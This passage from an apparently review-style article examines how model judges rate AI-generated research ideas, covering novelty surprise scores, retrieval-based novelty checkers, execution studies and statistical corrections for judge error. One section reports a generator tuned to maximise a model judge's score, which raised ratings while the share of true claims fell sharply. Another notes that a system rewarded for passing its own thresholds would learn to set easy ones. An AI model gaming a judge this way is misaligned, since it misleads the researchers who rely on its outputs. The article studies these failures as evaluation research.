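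R fell as panels improved for all three generators on both benchmarks. Some of this fall is built into the formula, because as a panel's knowledge improves, π approaches T for every claim and R approaches zero for every generator. So a low R under a strong panel doesn't mean that the claims are obvious to people in the field.

Changing the panel also distorts comparisons between generators. Under the study's standard rule, Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 judge Opus 5.5's claims, while Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5 judge Sonnet 5.5's, so a weaker panel judges the stronger generator. Opus 5.5 received 3.71 and Sonnet 5.5 received 1.10, a difference of 2.61. When GPT-6 Astra judged both, the difference was 0.46. Opus 5.5 is ahead either way, but excluding the strongest model from the panel that judges its own claims exaggerates its lead.

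The choice of panel can reverse a conclusion. In another condition, a generator designs 100 small experiments and reads their results before making its claims. Compared with proposing claims directly, this lowered Opus 5.5's R by 0.31 when Haiku 5.5 was the panel and raised it by 1.25 when GPT-6 Astra was. This is probably because GPT-6 Astra already expected many of the claims that Opus 5.5 made directly, and the experiments led Opus 5.5 to make fewer of them. Yang and Shi suggest that learning from evidence may look surprising only to a panel that knows at least as much as the generator. With a weaker panel, the generator already gets credit for what it knew before seeing the evidence.

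### What was planned and what was confounded

Yang and Shi pre-registered much of the study, writing down their predictions and tests before running each stage. But they introduced R after seeing earlier results and pre-registered it only for later stages. The comparison across panels, including the fall from 5.15 to 1.03, is post hoc. Adding GPT-6 Astra to Opus 5.5's standard panel was a pre-registered test. It raised the experiments' gain from 0.19, which could be chance, to 0.90, which was statistically significant. That gain disappeared under some other ways of calibrating the panel.

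The results could also reflect whether a panel included another leading model rather than how much the panel knew. For Opus 5.5, every panel of other models with a high AUC included GPT-6 Astra, and no panel for any generator on NAS-Bench-201 had an AUC between 0.74 and 0.87.

Opus 5.5's own probabilities help separate these explanations, because they have an AUC of 0.88 and do not involve GPT-6 Astra. When measured against these probabilities, Opus 5.5's direct claims had an R of 1.93, and the experiments raised R by 0.91. Both results are closer to those under GPT-6 Astra than to those under Haiku 5.5. This favours knowledge as the explanation, but this analysis was also post hoc.

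Both benchmarks are public, so a model may also have learned parts of the tables in training. A generator that has memorized more of them than its panel gets a higher R without any new reasoning. The study has no record of what specialists believed or had published about these claims, so R measures only how much a claim surprises the panel. This corresponds to the first of Boden's three kinds of surprise, an unlikely outcome.

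### How a badly put question created surprise

An earlier version of the study shows that a score can also depend on how researchers ask the panel what it knows. In that version, Yang and Shi asked only for the probability that a change had a larger effect under the condition, and subtracted it from 100% to get the probability of a smaller effect.

Suppose a panel gives 20% to a larger effect, 10% to a smaller effect and 70% to no consistent difference. Subtracting the 20% from 100% assigns 80% to a smaller effect, although the panel gave it only 10%. If the effect turns out to be smaller, the result counts as expected under the original score, even though the panel thought it unlikely. More than half of the true claims on each benchmark were of this kind, and none of them could count as surprising.

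Under this score, running experiments nearly doubled Opus 5.5's number of surprising true claims on NAS-Bench-201, from 1.08 to 2.12 per set. The result passed a pre-registered test, which protected the analysis from later adjustments but not from a faulty measure. The experiments had mainly led Opus 5.5 to propose more claims about larger effects, the only ones that could earn credit. When the researchers asked about all three outcomes, the number of surprising true claims fell slightly with experiments, from 6.96 to 6.21.

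### A gain that did not depend on the panel

Having Sonnet 5.5 select from its own drafts raised R under all eight panels that Yang and Shi tried. The model drafted 30 claims about NAS-Bench-201, then chose ten in a separate call, under instructions to keep claims that it considered at least 55% likely but expected other models to consider less than 50% likely. Compared with proposing ten claims directly, this raised R by 1.77 and the share of true claims from 79% to 83%. The gain in R ranged from 1.25 to 1.82 depending on the panel.

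The selection rule may not work as written. In separate ratings, Sonnet 5.5 gave a probability of at least 55% to only 27% of the claims it had kept, compared with 45% of those it had dropped. The gain also depended on a few repeated claims. Avoiding the claim about the 3×3 convolution contributed the most. The panel considered that claim 97% likely, and it missed the threshold by 0.07 points. After the researchers adjusted for the repetition, the gain remained clear against the standard panel but was no longer distinguishable from zero against Sonnet 5.5's own probabilities. The main test covered one generator on one benchmark.

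### Searching the literature

Retrieval can reduce a judge's dependence on memory by giving it earlier papers to compare with the idea. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe a system in *OpenNovelty* that does this in four stages, and they have run it on more than 500 ICLR 2026 submissions.

First, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads the submission, summarises its main task in 5 to 15 words, and extracts one to three claimed contributions. It writes a search query for the task and for each contribution, plus two paraphrases of each query in case earlier authors used different terms. This gives 6 to 12 queries.

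An academic search engine then runs the queries. The system removes duplicates, the submission itself, weak matches and papers published later. It ranks the rest by relevance rather than citations, since a very recent paper may be important but not yet cited. It keeps up to 50 papers on the main task and up to 10 on each contribution. In one example, this reduced 2,328 search results to 73 papers.

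In the third stage, the model arranges the papers on the main task into a tree of related approaches. It also compares the full text of the submission with each paper on a contribution, one at a time, and gives one of three verdicts. "Can refute" means the earlier paper contains substantially the same idea, "cannot refute" means it doesn't provide enough evidence to challenge the claim, and "unclear" covers ambiguous cases. A "can refute" verdict must include matching quotations from both papers. Software checks that the quotations appear in the papers and changes the verdict to "cannot refute" if it can't verify them.

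The last stage arranges these results into a report without using a language model.

Requiring quotations prevents the system from inventing an earlier paper and lets a reader check every objection. But most failures, at any stage, make a submission look more novel. A badly worded query can miss the decisive paper, or the search engine may not index it. The text extraction doesn't handle formulas reliably and the system ignores figures, so it may not recognise the same mathematics in a different notation. Comparing the submission with one paper at a time can also miss that its idea is an obvious combination of two earlier ones.

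Zhang and colleagues accept that the system will miss some earlier work, because they consider a false accusation more harmful to authors. They also warn that "cannot refute" means only that no retrieved paper refuted the claim. They have not yet measured how often the system's output matches experts' verdicts.

### What an empty search proves

No search can prove a claim of novelty, because it may have missed an earlier paper, and one is enough to disprove the claim. This problem affects the evaluation of reviewers as well as ideas. *PRISM* (Phan, Huynh et al., 2026) compared human reviews of 600 machine-learning papers with reviews from five automated systems. For each statement about novelty in a review, PRISM searches for earlier papers and uses a model to score how well they support the statement, from −2 to +2. It averages the scores from the three most relevant papers for each statement,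 then rescales the review's average to a 0–1 scale.

For every reviewer, human or automated, statements that a paper was novel received more support than statements that it wasn't. According to Phan and colleagues, this is because a claim of novelty looks supported whenever the search finds no close match, while a claim that an idea isn't new needs a specific earlier paper that contains it.

A reviewer can score well by being generous. SEA, a model tuned on peer reviews, called the work novel in 83% of its statements and had the highest average score, 0.854. Human reviewers called it novel in 62% of theirs and averaged 0.802. DeepReview, the most sceptical system, did so in 41% and had the lowest average, 0.769.

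An audit found that the search returned only 34% of the earlier works that the papers' reviewers had cited, so an empty result can be weak evidence of novelty. The auditors considered the evidence sufficient for 17% of the statements, and the search often returned the paper under review as evidence about its own novelty. Phan and colleagues recommend SEA for checking novelty claims against the literature, which seems premature when the search misses so much relevant work. SEA came first with all three models they used for scoring, but the score favours agreement with authors.

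An empty search is stronger evidence that an idea is new when the search finds more of the earlier papers. Suppose half of 100 ideas are new and a search finds the earlier paper for 34% of the old ones. The search comes back empty for all 50 new ideas and for 33 old ones, so an empty search raises the probability that an idea is new from 50% to only 60%. If the search found 90% of the earlier papers, the probability would rise to 91%. A judge that called an idea new after every empty search would have a true acceptance rate of 100% with either search, but a false acceptance rate of 66% with the first and 10% with the second.

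Experience with the Erdős problems suggests that mistaking known results for new ones is common even in a field with clear statements and careful readers. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a study that screened 700 problems listed as open. Of the 13 problems the study addressed, five had solutions that seemed new and eight had solutions already in print. A public register of AI contributions to the problems lists 57 full or partial solutions for which nobody has found comparable earlier work, and 24 for which someone found it only afterwards. So about 30% of the contributions that might have looked new at first turned out to have a precedent, and that share can rise as people keep searching.

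### How much retrieval helps a judge

Retrieving related work has so far improved novelty ratings for only some judges. Sternlicht and colleagues gave each judge the abstracts of five related papers that were available before the submission deadline. When the test included generated ideas, macro-F1 changed by between −2.0 and +5.2 points, and only GPT-5.2's improvement was statistically significant. On human-written ideas alone, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 gained about 6 points each, but others changed little. In NovBench, Wu and colleagues found that adding retrieved text made models' comments noticeably less relevant to what was new about a paper.

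A judge given five abstracts may not see the paper that would settle whether an idea is new, or may see its method described too briefly to recognise it. Abstracts on similar topics can also make an idea look more familiar than it is. Text-based novelty measures, which performed near chance against scientists' ratings, have a similar weakness.

Even after a complete search, the judge must still decide how much an idea has to differ from earlier work to count as novel. Sternlicht and colleagues' standard prompt told judges not to give credit for trivial changes. When the researchers removed that instruction from the test with generated ideas, Claude Sonnet 4.5's macro-F1 rose by 12.7 points and Claude Opus 4.5's fell by 8.2, although neither judge's knowledge of the literature had changed.

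## Whether highly rated ideas turn out to be true or useful

A judge can correctly recognise that an idea is new and still give a high score to one that is false. Experts can make the same mistake, so agreement with them doesn't rule it out. Researchers have compared ratings with four kinds of outcome:

- Measured truth: the ideas are claims that a table of existing results can confirm or refute. The verdict is exact, but such claims are much narrower than most research ideas, and a true claim can be trivial.
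- Carrying the idea out: researchers do the work and see what happens. This comes closest to what a laboratory wants to know, but it's expensive, and a good idea can fail because someone executed it badly.
- Later publication or impact: the generator works from older literature, and the evaluator checks whether later papers resemble its ideas and how often other researchers cited them. A correct idea that nobody pursued scores zero.
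- Recovery of a later contribution: the evaluator picks a published paper, gives the generator only earlier literature, and checks whether it proposes the same thing. Every other good idea counts as a miss.

A false hypothesis can still lead to a widely cited paper. If the greenhouse-lamp experiment found that the lamps made no difference, the hypothesis that they did would be false, but researchers might still cite the paper often for reporting that result.

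### A system tuned to a judge's score

Yang and Shi used their tables of machine-learning results to test what happens when an idea-generating system is optimised for a judge's ratings. Claude Opus 5.5 revised the generator's instructions, including the roles it played, how many claims it drafted and how it chose ten of them. There were three rounds, each with three candidate revisions. Opus 5.5 was also the judge, and the score to maximise was the sum of its ratings for novelty and quality, each from 1 to 10.

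The researchers developed the system with Claude Sonnet 5.5 on NAS-Bench-201, then applied the same instructions to other generators and to HPOBench. The table compares the system with simply asking for ten claims.

| Benchmark | Generator | Judge's score, direct | Judge's score, tuned | True claims, direct | True claims, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-201 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | – | – | 79% | 43% |
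| NAS-Bench-201 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 8.25 | 8.88 | 87% | 28% |
| NAS-Bench-201 | GPT-6 Astra | 8.04 | 8.63 | 69% | 26% |
| HPOBench | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 8.12 | 9.17 | 82% | 43% |
| HPOBench | Claude Opus 5.5 | 8.17 | 9.96 | 90% | 42% |
| HPOBench | GPT-6 Astra | 8.33 | 8.63 | 89% | 35% |

The judge's score rose in every main test that measured it, and the share of true claims fell by between 46% and 68%. Yang and Shi predicted both effects before running the tests.

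The judge's prompt asked whether experts would find the claims surprising, and the tuned instructions banned two types of claim "because experts find them obvious". One type says that a change helps more or less depending on what it replaces, for example, that adding a convolution helps more where there was no connection before. The other type specifies a condition under which the changed part of the network has nothing to do.

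These types are also the most often true. On NAS-Bench-201, 27.5% of all possible claims about what a change replaces are true, compared with 17.3% of claims whose condition removes another connection and 6.7% of the rest. After tuning, the first group fell from 68% of Sonnet 5.5's claims to 3%, and the last group rose from 3% to 74%. If a generator picked claims at random in these proportions, the share that were true would fall from about 24% to 10%.

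The ban doesn't explain everything, because the tuned system also chose worse claims within the last group on HPOBench. All its claims there belonged to that group, and 35% to 43% of them were true. When the generators proposed claims of that kind without the tuned instructions, 80% to 96% were true.

GPT-6 Astra then judged the same sets. For all six combinations of benchmark and generator, it rated the tuned claims about one point higher on novelty and 0.5 to 1.0 points lower on quality, so the total rose by at most 0.33. An evaluator who used a second judge would have seen a warning sign here only by looking at the novelty and quality ratings separately.

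More persuasive explanations were not the main cause either. Each claim came with a sentence explaining why it might be true. When the researchers removed these sentences, Opus 5.5 still preferred the tuned sets in four of the six combinations.

All six rows of the table use one set of instructions from one optimisation run, so they are a case study rather than six replications. Another run might have found instructions that raised the judge's ratings with either less or more damage to truth. The experiment shows that tuning to a judge can have this effect, but not how often it does.

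### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

Experts' first impressions can also favour ideas that don't work. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), experts rated ideas for new ways of prompting language models, written by researchers or a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers then each carried out a randomly assigned idea. Humans had written 19 of these ideas and the model 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each idea and wrote a short paper on the results. A new group of 58 experts reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives the average scores out of 10.

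| Criterion | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every criterion. The model's ideas scored higher at first and lower at the end, but when each idea is counted once, the final differences could be due to chance. The study therefore shows that the model's early advantage disappeared, but not that the human ideas were better.

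Before anyone carried out the ideas, reviewers often assumed a method would work and rated how exciting that would be. Their overall scores correlated at 0.85 with excitement and 0.73 with novelty, but below 0.1 with feasibility. After seeing results, reviewers noticed missing comparisons, heavy computing requirements and methods that barely beat a simple prompt.

Changes during execution explain little of the drop. The researchers replaced the proposed human raters with automatic scoring in six of the model's ideas to save time and money, but excluding those ideas didn't change the conclusions. They also spent less time on the model's ideas (94 hours against 113), but reviewers rated the code and its faithfulness to the original idea about equally for both groups.

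Ratings before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases, and for the excitement of the model's ideas, the correlation was moderately negative. The scores before execution came from human experts, so a model judge that reproduced them perfectly would have made the same mistake.

The study is limited to one kind of research and a generator from 2024, and the scores after execution are still opinions, though better informed ones. The human ideas also weren't their writers' best work. On average, the writers placed them at about the top 43% of their own past ideas.

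### Letting agents run every experiment

Coding agents make such tests much easier to run. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six models seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, a model proposed five small experiments, set a threshold for each result, forecast whether the result would pass it, and ranked the experiments by how worthwhile they were. Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including the ones ranked last, so that the low-ranked ideas could be compared with the favourites.

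Three model auditors rated the value of the results. The models' top choices matched the auditors' favourite more often than random picks would, but there was no evidence that they did better than simply choosing the first experiment the model had written down.

Whether an experiment passes its threshold depends on who set the threshold, even though passing seems more objective than an auditor's rating. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol passed in 25% of their sound experiments, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 passed in 52%. The two GPT models usually required the edge of a confidence interval to clear the threshold, which is stricter than requiring the estimate itself to clear it. In one case, four sets of proposals tested the same effect, and reviewers read all four results as supporting it. Three used a threshold of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth used 8 and failed.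 A system rewarded for passing would learn to set easy thresholds.

Experiments that went beyond the paper in a non-obvious way also passed less often. This resembles the trade-off between novelty and truth in Yang and Shi's tables, but the two GPT models proposed about two thirds of these experiments, so those models' stricter thresholds may explain the lower pass rate.

### Comparing ideas with the papers that followed

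An evaluator can avoid running experiments by using the literature that has appeared since. Jiang (2026), in *HindSight*, had Llama-3.3-70B write 200 ideas on ten AI topics. Half came from a system that first retrieved papers published before June 2023, and half from a prompt with only the topic's name. Software then measured how similar each idea was to 27,589 papers published between June 2023 and December 2025, and counted a similarity of at least 0.96 as a match. An idea's score is the highest value among its matches of

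0.6 × c + 0.4 × v

where c is the paper's citation count scaled to run from 0 to 1, and v is 1 if the paper appeared at one of seven leading conferences and 0 otherwise. An idea with no match scores 0.

The retrieval-based ideas had a much higher average hindsight score than the ideas written without retrieval (0.297 against 0.119). The judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the two groups almost the same overall rating (7.44 and 7.40 out of 10) and rated the ideas written without retrieval as more novel. Within the retrieval-based half, the hindsight score had a rank correlation of −0.29 with judged novelty and +0.25 with judged feasibility. Yang and Shi cite the negative correlation as a reason to distrust novelty ratings. In the other half, the correlation with novelty was −0.14, which could be chance.

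The scoring method probably produces some of that negative correlation. An idea unlike anything published later gets a zero, so the score penalises originality whether or not the idea was any good. Jiang acknowledges this bias towards conformity and accepts it in order to measure whether ideas anticipate real research.

The score also reflects impact less than its formula implies. Citation counts are so uneven that c is close to zero for most papers. The median retrieval-based idea scored 0.403, about what an idea earns by matching one leading-conference paper with almost no citations. Leading conferences account for about 8% of the papers. If matches were random, an idea with nine of them, the average for the retrieval-based half, would match at least one such paper 53% of the time, compared with 8% for an idea with one match. Ideas on crowded topics, which match more papers, therefore have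 a large advantage.

Llama-3.3-70B may also have learned about some of the "future" papers, because its training data run to December 2023, six months past the study's cutoff. Jiang describes these six months as a safety margin, but preventing this overlap requires a model whose training data end before the cutoff. The study also used only one judge, so it can't show whether stronger judges would make the same error.

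### Recovering the contribution of a later paper

*InsightPro* includes a test of whether 11 idea-generating systems could propose the ideas in 69 papers, given only the literature available before the month each paper was submitted. All systems used Claude Opus 4.6 or 4.8 and could submit ten proposals per paper. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 graded each proposal from 0 (unrelated to the paper) to 3 (substantially the same problem and mechanism), and only the best of the ten counted. A grade of 1 or more was a hit on the paper's research direction, and 2 or more was a hit on its mechanism.

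| System | Direction hits, Astra judge | Direction hits, Opus judge | Mechanism hits, Astra judge | Mechanism hits, Opus judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsightPro, group of agents | 79% | 68% | 21% | 11% |
| InsightPro, single agent | 75% | 66% | 19% | 7% |
| SciAgents | 70% | 45% | 10% | 5% |
| DeepScientist | 53% | 40% | 11% | 6% |
| ResearchAgent | 46% | 30% | 7% | 4% |

Finding the right direction was much easier than finding the mechanism. If each of the ten proposals had the same independent chance of success, a 21% hit rate would mean that each recovered the mechanism only 2.3% of the time.

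High ratings were a poor guide to this ability. Among the nine rival systems, ResearchAgent had the highest ratings for novelty against the literature when GPT-6 Astra generated the ideas, and SciAgents had the lowest, but SciAgents did far better than ResearchAgent in the recovery test. In GPT-6 Astra's ratings, the rank correlation between novelty and recovery grade is −0.25 across the nine rivals and +0.23 when InsightPro's two workflows are included. With so few systems, neither correlation can be distinguished from zero. The two tests also used different generators, which may explain part of the mismatch.

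The Opus models may have learned about some of the target papers in training, so a recovered contribution isn't necessarily a discovery. A judge must also decide how close a proposal has to be to count as a match, and the two judges often disagreed. The test measures whether a system can propose what somebody later did, not whether that work was right, and nobody carried out the systems' own ideas.

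### Reading a model's probabilities instead of asking it

If a model's ratings are unreliable, its probabilities may contain better information. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (Rajwal, Das and Ghosal, 2026) tested this on 1,323 papers from 12 disciplines. Each paper came with its background, its research question and 16 candidate hypotheses, one of which was the paper's own.

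They placed each hypothesis after the background and question and recorded the probability that the model assigned to each token (a word or part of a word). The score is

S = −(1/n) × sum of log P(token)

where n is the number of tokens in the hypothesis. The hypothesis with the lowest S is the one that the model finds most predictable. A variant uses the raw values that a model computes before it converts them to probabilities.

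This method put the paper's own hypothesis first 33.0% of the time, averaged over seven open models and both versions. GPT-5, which received all 16 candidates in a prompt and had to name its top five, put it first 16.6% of the time, and random choice would do so 6.25% of the time. The best result, 53.1%, came from Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, but the researchers picked it from 14 combinations of model and version after seeing the results.

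Rajwal and colleagues also report that GPT-5 ranked the real hypothesis above a competing one in 37.4% of pairs. This is worse than random only because they placed the real hypothesis last of the 16 whenever it was missing from GPT-5's top five. If they had given it the average place among the 11 unranked candidates instead, the figure would be about 57%.

The method may also favor good writing. Experts wrote the real hypotheses, which may be more fluent than the alternatives, and fluent text is more predictable. The success of a one-billion-parameter model makes it more plausible that the method relies on a surface cue like fluency. The comparison includes only one prompted model and one prompt, so it can't show that reading probabilities generally works better than prompting.

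Even if the advantage is real, it applies only to recognising hypotheses that researchers went on to publish. Choosing the most predictable candidate would work against a surprising but correct idea. Perplexity, which is calculated from the same token probabilities, was near chance on novelty in the large survey of scientists.

### When models choose better experiments than experts

Experts are a useful standard for a judge only as long as their choices are better than the model's. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this with eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. A model or a human expert chose an experiment, read the results and chose the next one. The same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, ran the experiments in every attempt, so programming skill made little difference. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one graphics processor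 and ended with a measured score.

The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two per problem, and used the best expert attempt on each problem as the baseline. They then calculated

multiplier = (computing time the expert needed) / (computing time the model needed)

for both to reach the same score. If an expert needs 40 hours and a model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the eight problems, but comparing everyone on the other seven gave almost the same result.

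The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. A second measure, the quality of the final result regardless of computing time, has doubled only every 14.6 months, without accelerating. The models' speed in reaching an expert's result is therefore improving faster than their lead over that result.

In Baig and colleagues' test of AI safety proposals, even the best judge matched expert preferences less often than an experienced researcher would. That comparison treats every disagreement as the judge's mistake. If a judge is better than the experts at predicting what will work, some of those disagreements are the experts' mistakes, which can't be identified from an agreement score.

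Opus 5.5's result doesn't show that models have reached this point as judges of ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn supplied the problems, so the test doesn't cover deciding what is worth studying, and they chose problems with quick feedback and easily measured success. The models could also learn from each experiment before choosing the next, whereas a judge has to rate a proposal before there are any results. Kanke's experiments required a choice in advance, and Opus 5.5 and the other models weren't shown to choose better than if they had taken their ideas in the order they wrote them down.

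## Ways to correct the ratings or do without a strong judge

The formula for a judge's acceptance rate, p = FA + s × (TA − FA), also works in reverse. If an evaluator knows how often a judge accepts sound ideas (TA) and flawed ones (FA), the share of a generator's ideas that are sound is

s = (p − FA) / (TA − FA)

Epidemiologists use the same correction, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Here it requires experts to label a sample of ideas as sound or flawed. The judge rates the same sample, and the evaluator counts how often the judge accepted sound ideas and how often it accepted flawed ones.

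The judge's error rates must be estimated from labelled ideas by each generator, because the rates can differ between generators. In the earlier invented example, the judge accepted 62% of generator A's ideas and 70% of generator B's. For A, TA = 0.9 and FA = 0.2, so the corrected rate is (0.62 − 0.2)/0.7 = 0.60, which is A's true share of sound ideas. B's flaws are harder to spot, so the judge's FA for B is 0.5, and the corrected rate is (0.70 − 0.5)/0.4 = 0.50, which is B's true share. If an evaluator labelled only A's ideas and applied those error rates to B, B's corrected rate would be 0.71, and its undeserved lead would grow from 8 points to 11.

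### Sharing error rates between generators

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows the same failure with real models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from MMLU-Pro, and Mistral Large judged whether each answer was right. On the biology questions, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. The table shows what an evaluator would have estimated from the judge's verdicts.

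| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Formula, one set of error rates for both generators | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Formula, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw verdicts put the wrong model ahead, and the correction with shared rates made the error much larger. TA − FA was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. This fits the pattern that better generators make errors that are harder to spot, although two generators are too few to establish this.

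Using separate error rates avoided the confident mistake, but the resulting interval was too wide to be useful. The formula divides by TA − FA, so a small difference between these rates magnifies errors in the other numbers. The average SoundnessBench judge's rates were about 18 points apart, so a one-point error in the acceptance rate would shift the estimated share of sound proposals by 5.6 points.

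Fiedler recommends checking whether TA − FA is similar for two generators before applying one set of rates to both, but warns that similarity isn't enough. For example, a judge with a TA of 0.9 and an FA of 0.2 for one generator, and a TA of 1.0 and an FA of 0.3 for another, has a difference of 0.7 for both. If half of the second generator's ideas are sound, the judge accepts 65% of them, and correcting with the first generator's rates gives an estimate of 64% sound instead of 50%. In the mathematics part of the study, TA − FA did not clearly differ between the two models, and they were almost equally accurate. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

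Labelling every generator's work is expensive, so some researchers try to predict a judge's errors on new generators from its errors on old ones. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from the AICET research centre at the National University of Singapore, describes a regression that does this for generators' feedback on 366 faulty Python programs. People spent about 200 hours labelling the feedback from five generators. The correction reduced the largest error in a generator's estimated score to 1.2%, half that of the best panel of judges. But people had labelled feedback from only six of the 14 generators in the dataset, and a regression fitted to known generators may fail for a much stronger one.

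### Subtracting the judge's average error

Prediction-powered inference, the last method in the table, corrects the judge's average error without dividing by TA − FA. Its basic form is

estimate = (judge's acceptance rate on unlabelled ideas) + (experts' rate − judge's rate on labelled ideas)

Suppose the judge accepts 70% of 1,000 unlabelled proposals from generator B. Experts label another 100 and find 50 sound, while the judge accepts 71 of those 100. The corrected estimate of the share of B's proposals that are sound is 70% + (50% − 71%) = 49%.

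PPI++, the refined version that Fiedler tested, gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less informative. If the judge is useless, it uses only the experts' labels. This is why its intervals stayed reasonable in biology, where it was the only method that correctly put Gemma ahead. It still exaggerated Gemma's lead, and its interval missed the true value. No correction is trustworthy when TA − FA is close to zero for one of the generators.

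Correcting for a specific bias, such as a preference for long answers, requires less labelling but a stronger assumption. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) finds that removing a judge's length preference helps only if length is unrelated to quality. In a collection of machine-written summaries, length correlated at 0.79 with human quality scores, and the correction made the best summaries harder to find. On Nectar, a set of prompts with seven ranked answers each, the correction reduced the share of top-two answers recovered from 58% to 52%. This result is weaker evidence because GPT-4 produced Nectar's reference rankings and may itself have preferred longer answers. Longer research proposals may be sounder but no more important, so the same correction could improve ratings of importance and worsen ratings of soundness.

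### Limiting the error rates to plausible values

With few labels, estimates of TA and FA can be far off by chance. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* uses constrained maximum likelihood to estimate s, TA and FA together while keeping the two error rates within bounds.

Every labelled idea belongs to one of four groups, with these probabilities:

- sound and accepted: s × TA
- sound and rejected: s × (1 − TA)
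- flawed and accepted: (1 − s) × FA
- flawed and rejected: (1 − s) × (1 − FA)

An unlabelled idea is either accepted, with probability p, or rejected, with probability 1 − p. The method searches for the values of s, TA and FA that make the observed counts most probable. (The original equations estimate the share of failures instead of the share of sound items, but the calculation is the same.)

The bounds come from the labelled ideas. If experts find ten flawed ideas and the judge accepted five of them, the 75% credible interval for FA runs from about 0.34 to 0.66, and the search stays within that range. With 50 flawed ideas and 25 acceptances, the interval narrows to about 0.42 to 0.58. If the intervals for the two rates are independent, both contain the true values only about 56% of the time. The intervals are deliberately narrow to reduce random variation, although this introduces some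 bias.

The benefit is modest, with a mean squared error up to about 9% lower than with comparable methods. A version that estimates separate rates for different levels of judge confidence reduced the error by up to about 30%, with the largest reductions when labels were scarce. If squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, these maximum reductions are equivalent to having about 10% and 43% more labels.

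The method assumes that one generator produced both the labelled and the unlabelled outputs. It can handle a strength gap if experts label that generator's own ideas. Bounds based on a weaker generator's outputs would exclude the correct FA and keep the estimate near the wrong answer. In the invented example, an upper bound of 0.3 on FA would rule out B's true value of 0.5.

### How many expert labels a judge can save

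A weak judge can reverse the ranking of stronger models. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and models X and Y are graded against its answers. Both models get those 80 questions right. Of the other 20, X gets 5 right and Y gets 15, so their true scores are 85 and 95. On those 20 questions, a model matches the judge only when the model is also wrong, so the judge gives X a score of 80 + 15 = 95 and Y a score of 80 + 5 = 85.

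In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that this reversal holds in general for yes-or-no questions when every model correctly answers all the questions the judge gets right. They then ask how many expert labels a judge can save once an evaluator corrects for the judge's bias.

Their main theorem concerns a judge that is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. Let a be the share of items on which the judge's verdict matches the true label, so that

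a = s × TA + (1 − s) × (1 − FA)

If a is at least 0.5 and no higher than s, no unbiased method can more than double the effective number of expert labels. With 100 expert labels and unlimited verdicts from the judge, the estimate is at most as precise as one from 200 expert labels alone.

The theorem assumes that each item has a true label of sound or flawed, that the evaluator picks items at random, and that the evaluator knows nothing about the judge's error rates beyond what the sample shows. "Unbiased" means the estimate is right on average over repeated samples.

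The proof has two steps. Dorner and colleagues first use the Cramér–Rao bound, a general limit on the precision of unbiased estimates, to show that the best possible method is a version of prediction-powered inference. Even with unlimited verdicts, it multiplies the value of each label by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. In the terms used here,

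ρ² = s(1 − s)(TA − FA)² / (p(1 − p))

The second step finds the largest possible ρ² when a is no higher than s, and shows that it is at most one half.

Suppose, for example, that 90 of 100 ideas are sound and the judge is right about 90 of the 100. The best such judge rejects all 10 flawed ideas but also 10 sound ones, so half of its rejections are wrong. This gives ρ² = 0.44, which makes 100 labels worth 180. If the share of sound ideas and the judge's accuracy rise together towards 100%, ρ² approaches one half and each label becomes worth almost two.

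High agreement between a judge and the labels doesn't guarantee that fewer labels are needed. If 90% of ideas are sound and a judge accepts 90% of ideas at random, it will be right 82% of the time and its average score will be correct. But its verdicts are uncorrelated with the labels, so combining the two gives no more precision than using the labels alone.

In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, the factor stayed below 2 except when leading 2024 models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using a judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped a little, but the factor was still below 2 when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5. A judge that makes fewer mistakes than the generator can save more, and if it makes half as many, the limit rises from 2 to 4.

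The theorem measures the generator's strength by s, which fits exam questions better than research. If a strong generator proposes risky ideas, perhaps only 30% of them are sound, and a mediocre judge could then satisfy a > s. The formula for ρ² still applies, and for published judges of research proposals it gives a smaller gain than the theorem would allow. On SoundnessBench, where 58% of the proposals were sound by the reviewers' labels, 100 labels would be worth 118 with GPT-5.4's rates under the standard prompt, and 106 with the mean rates of all 12 judges.

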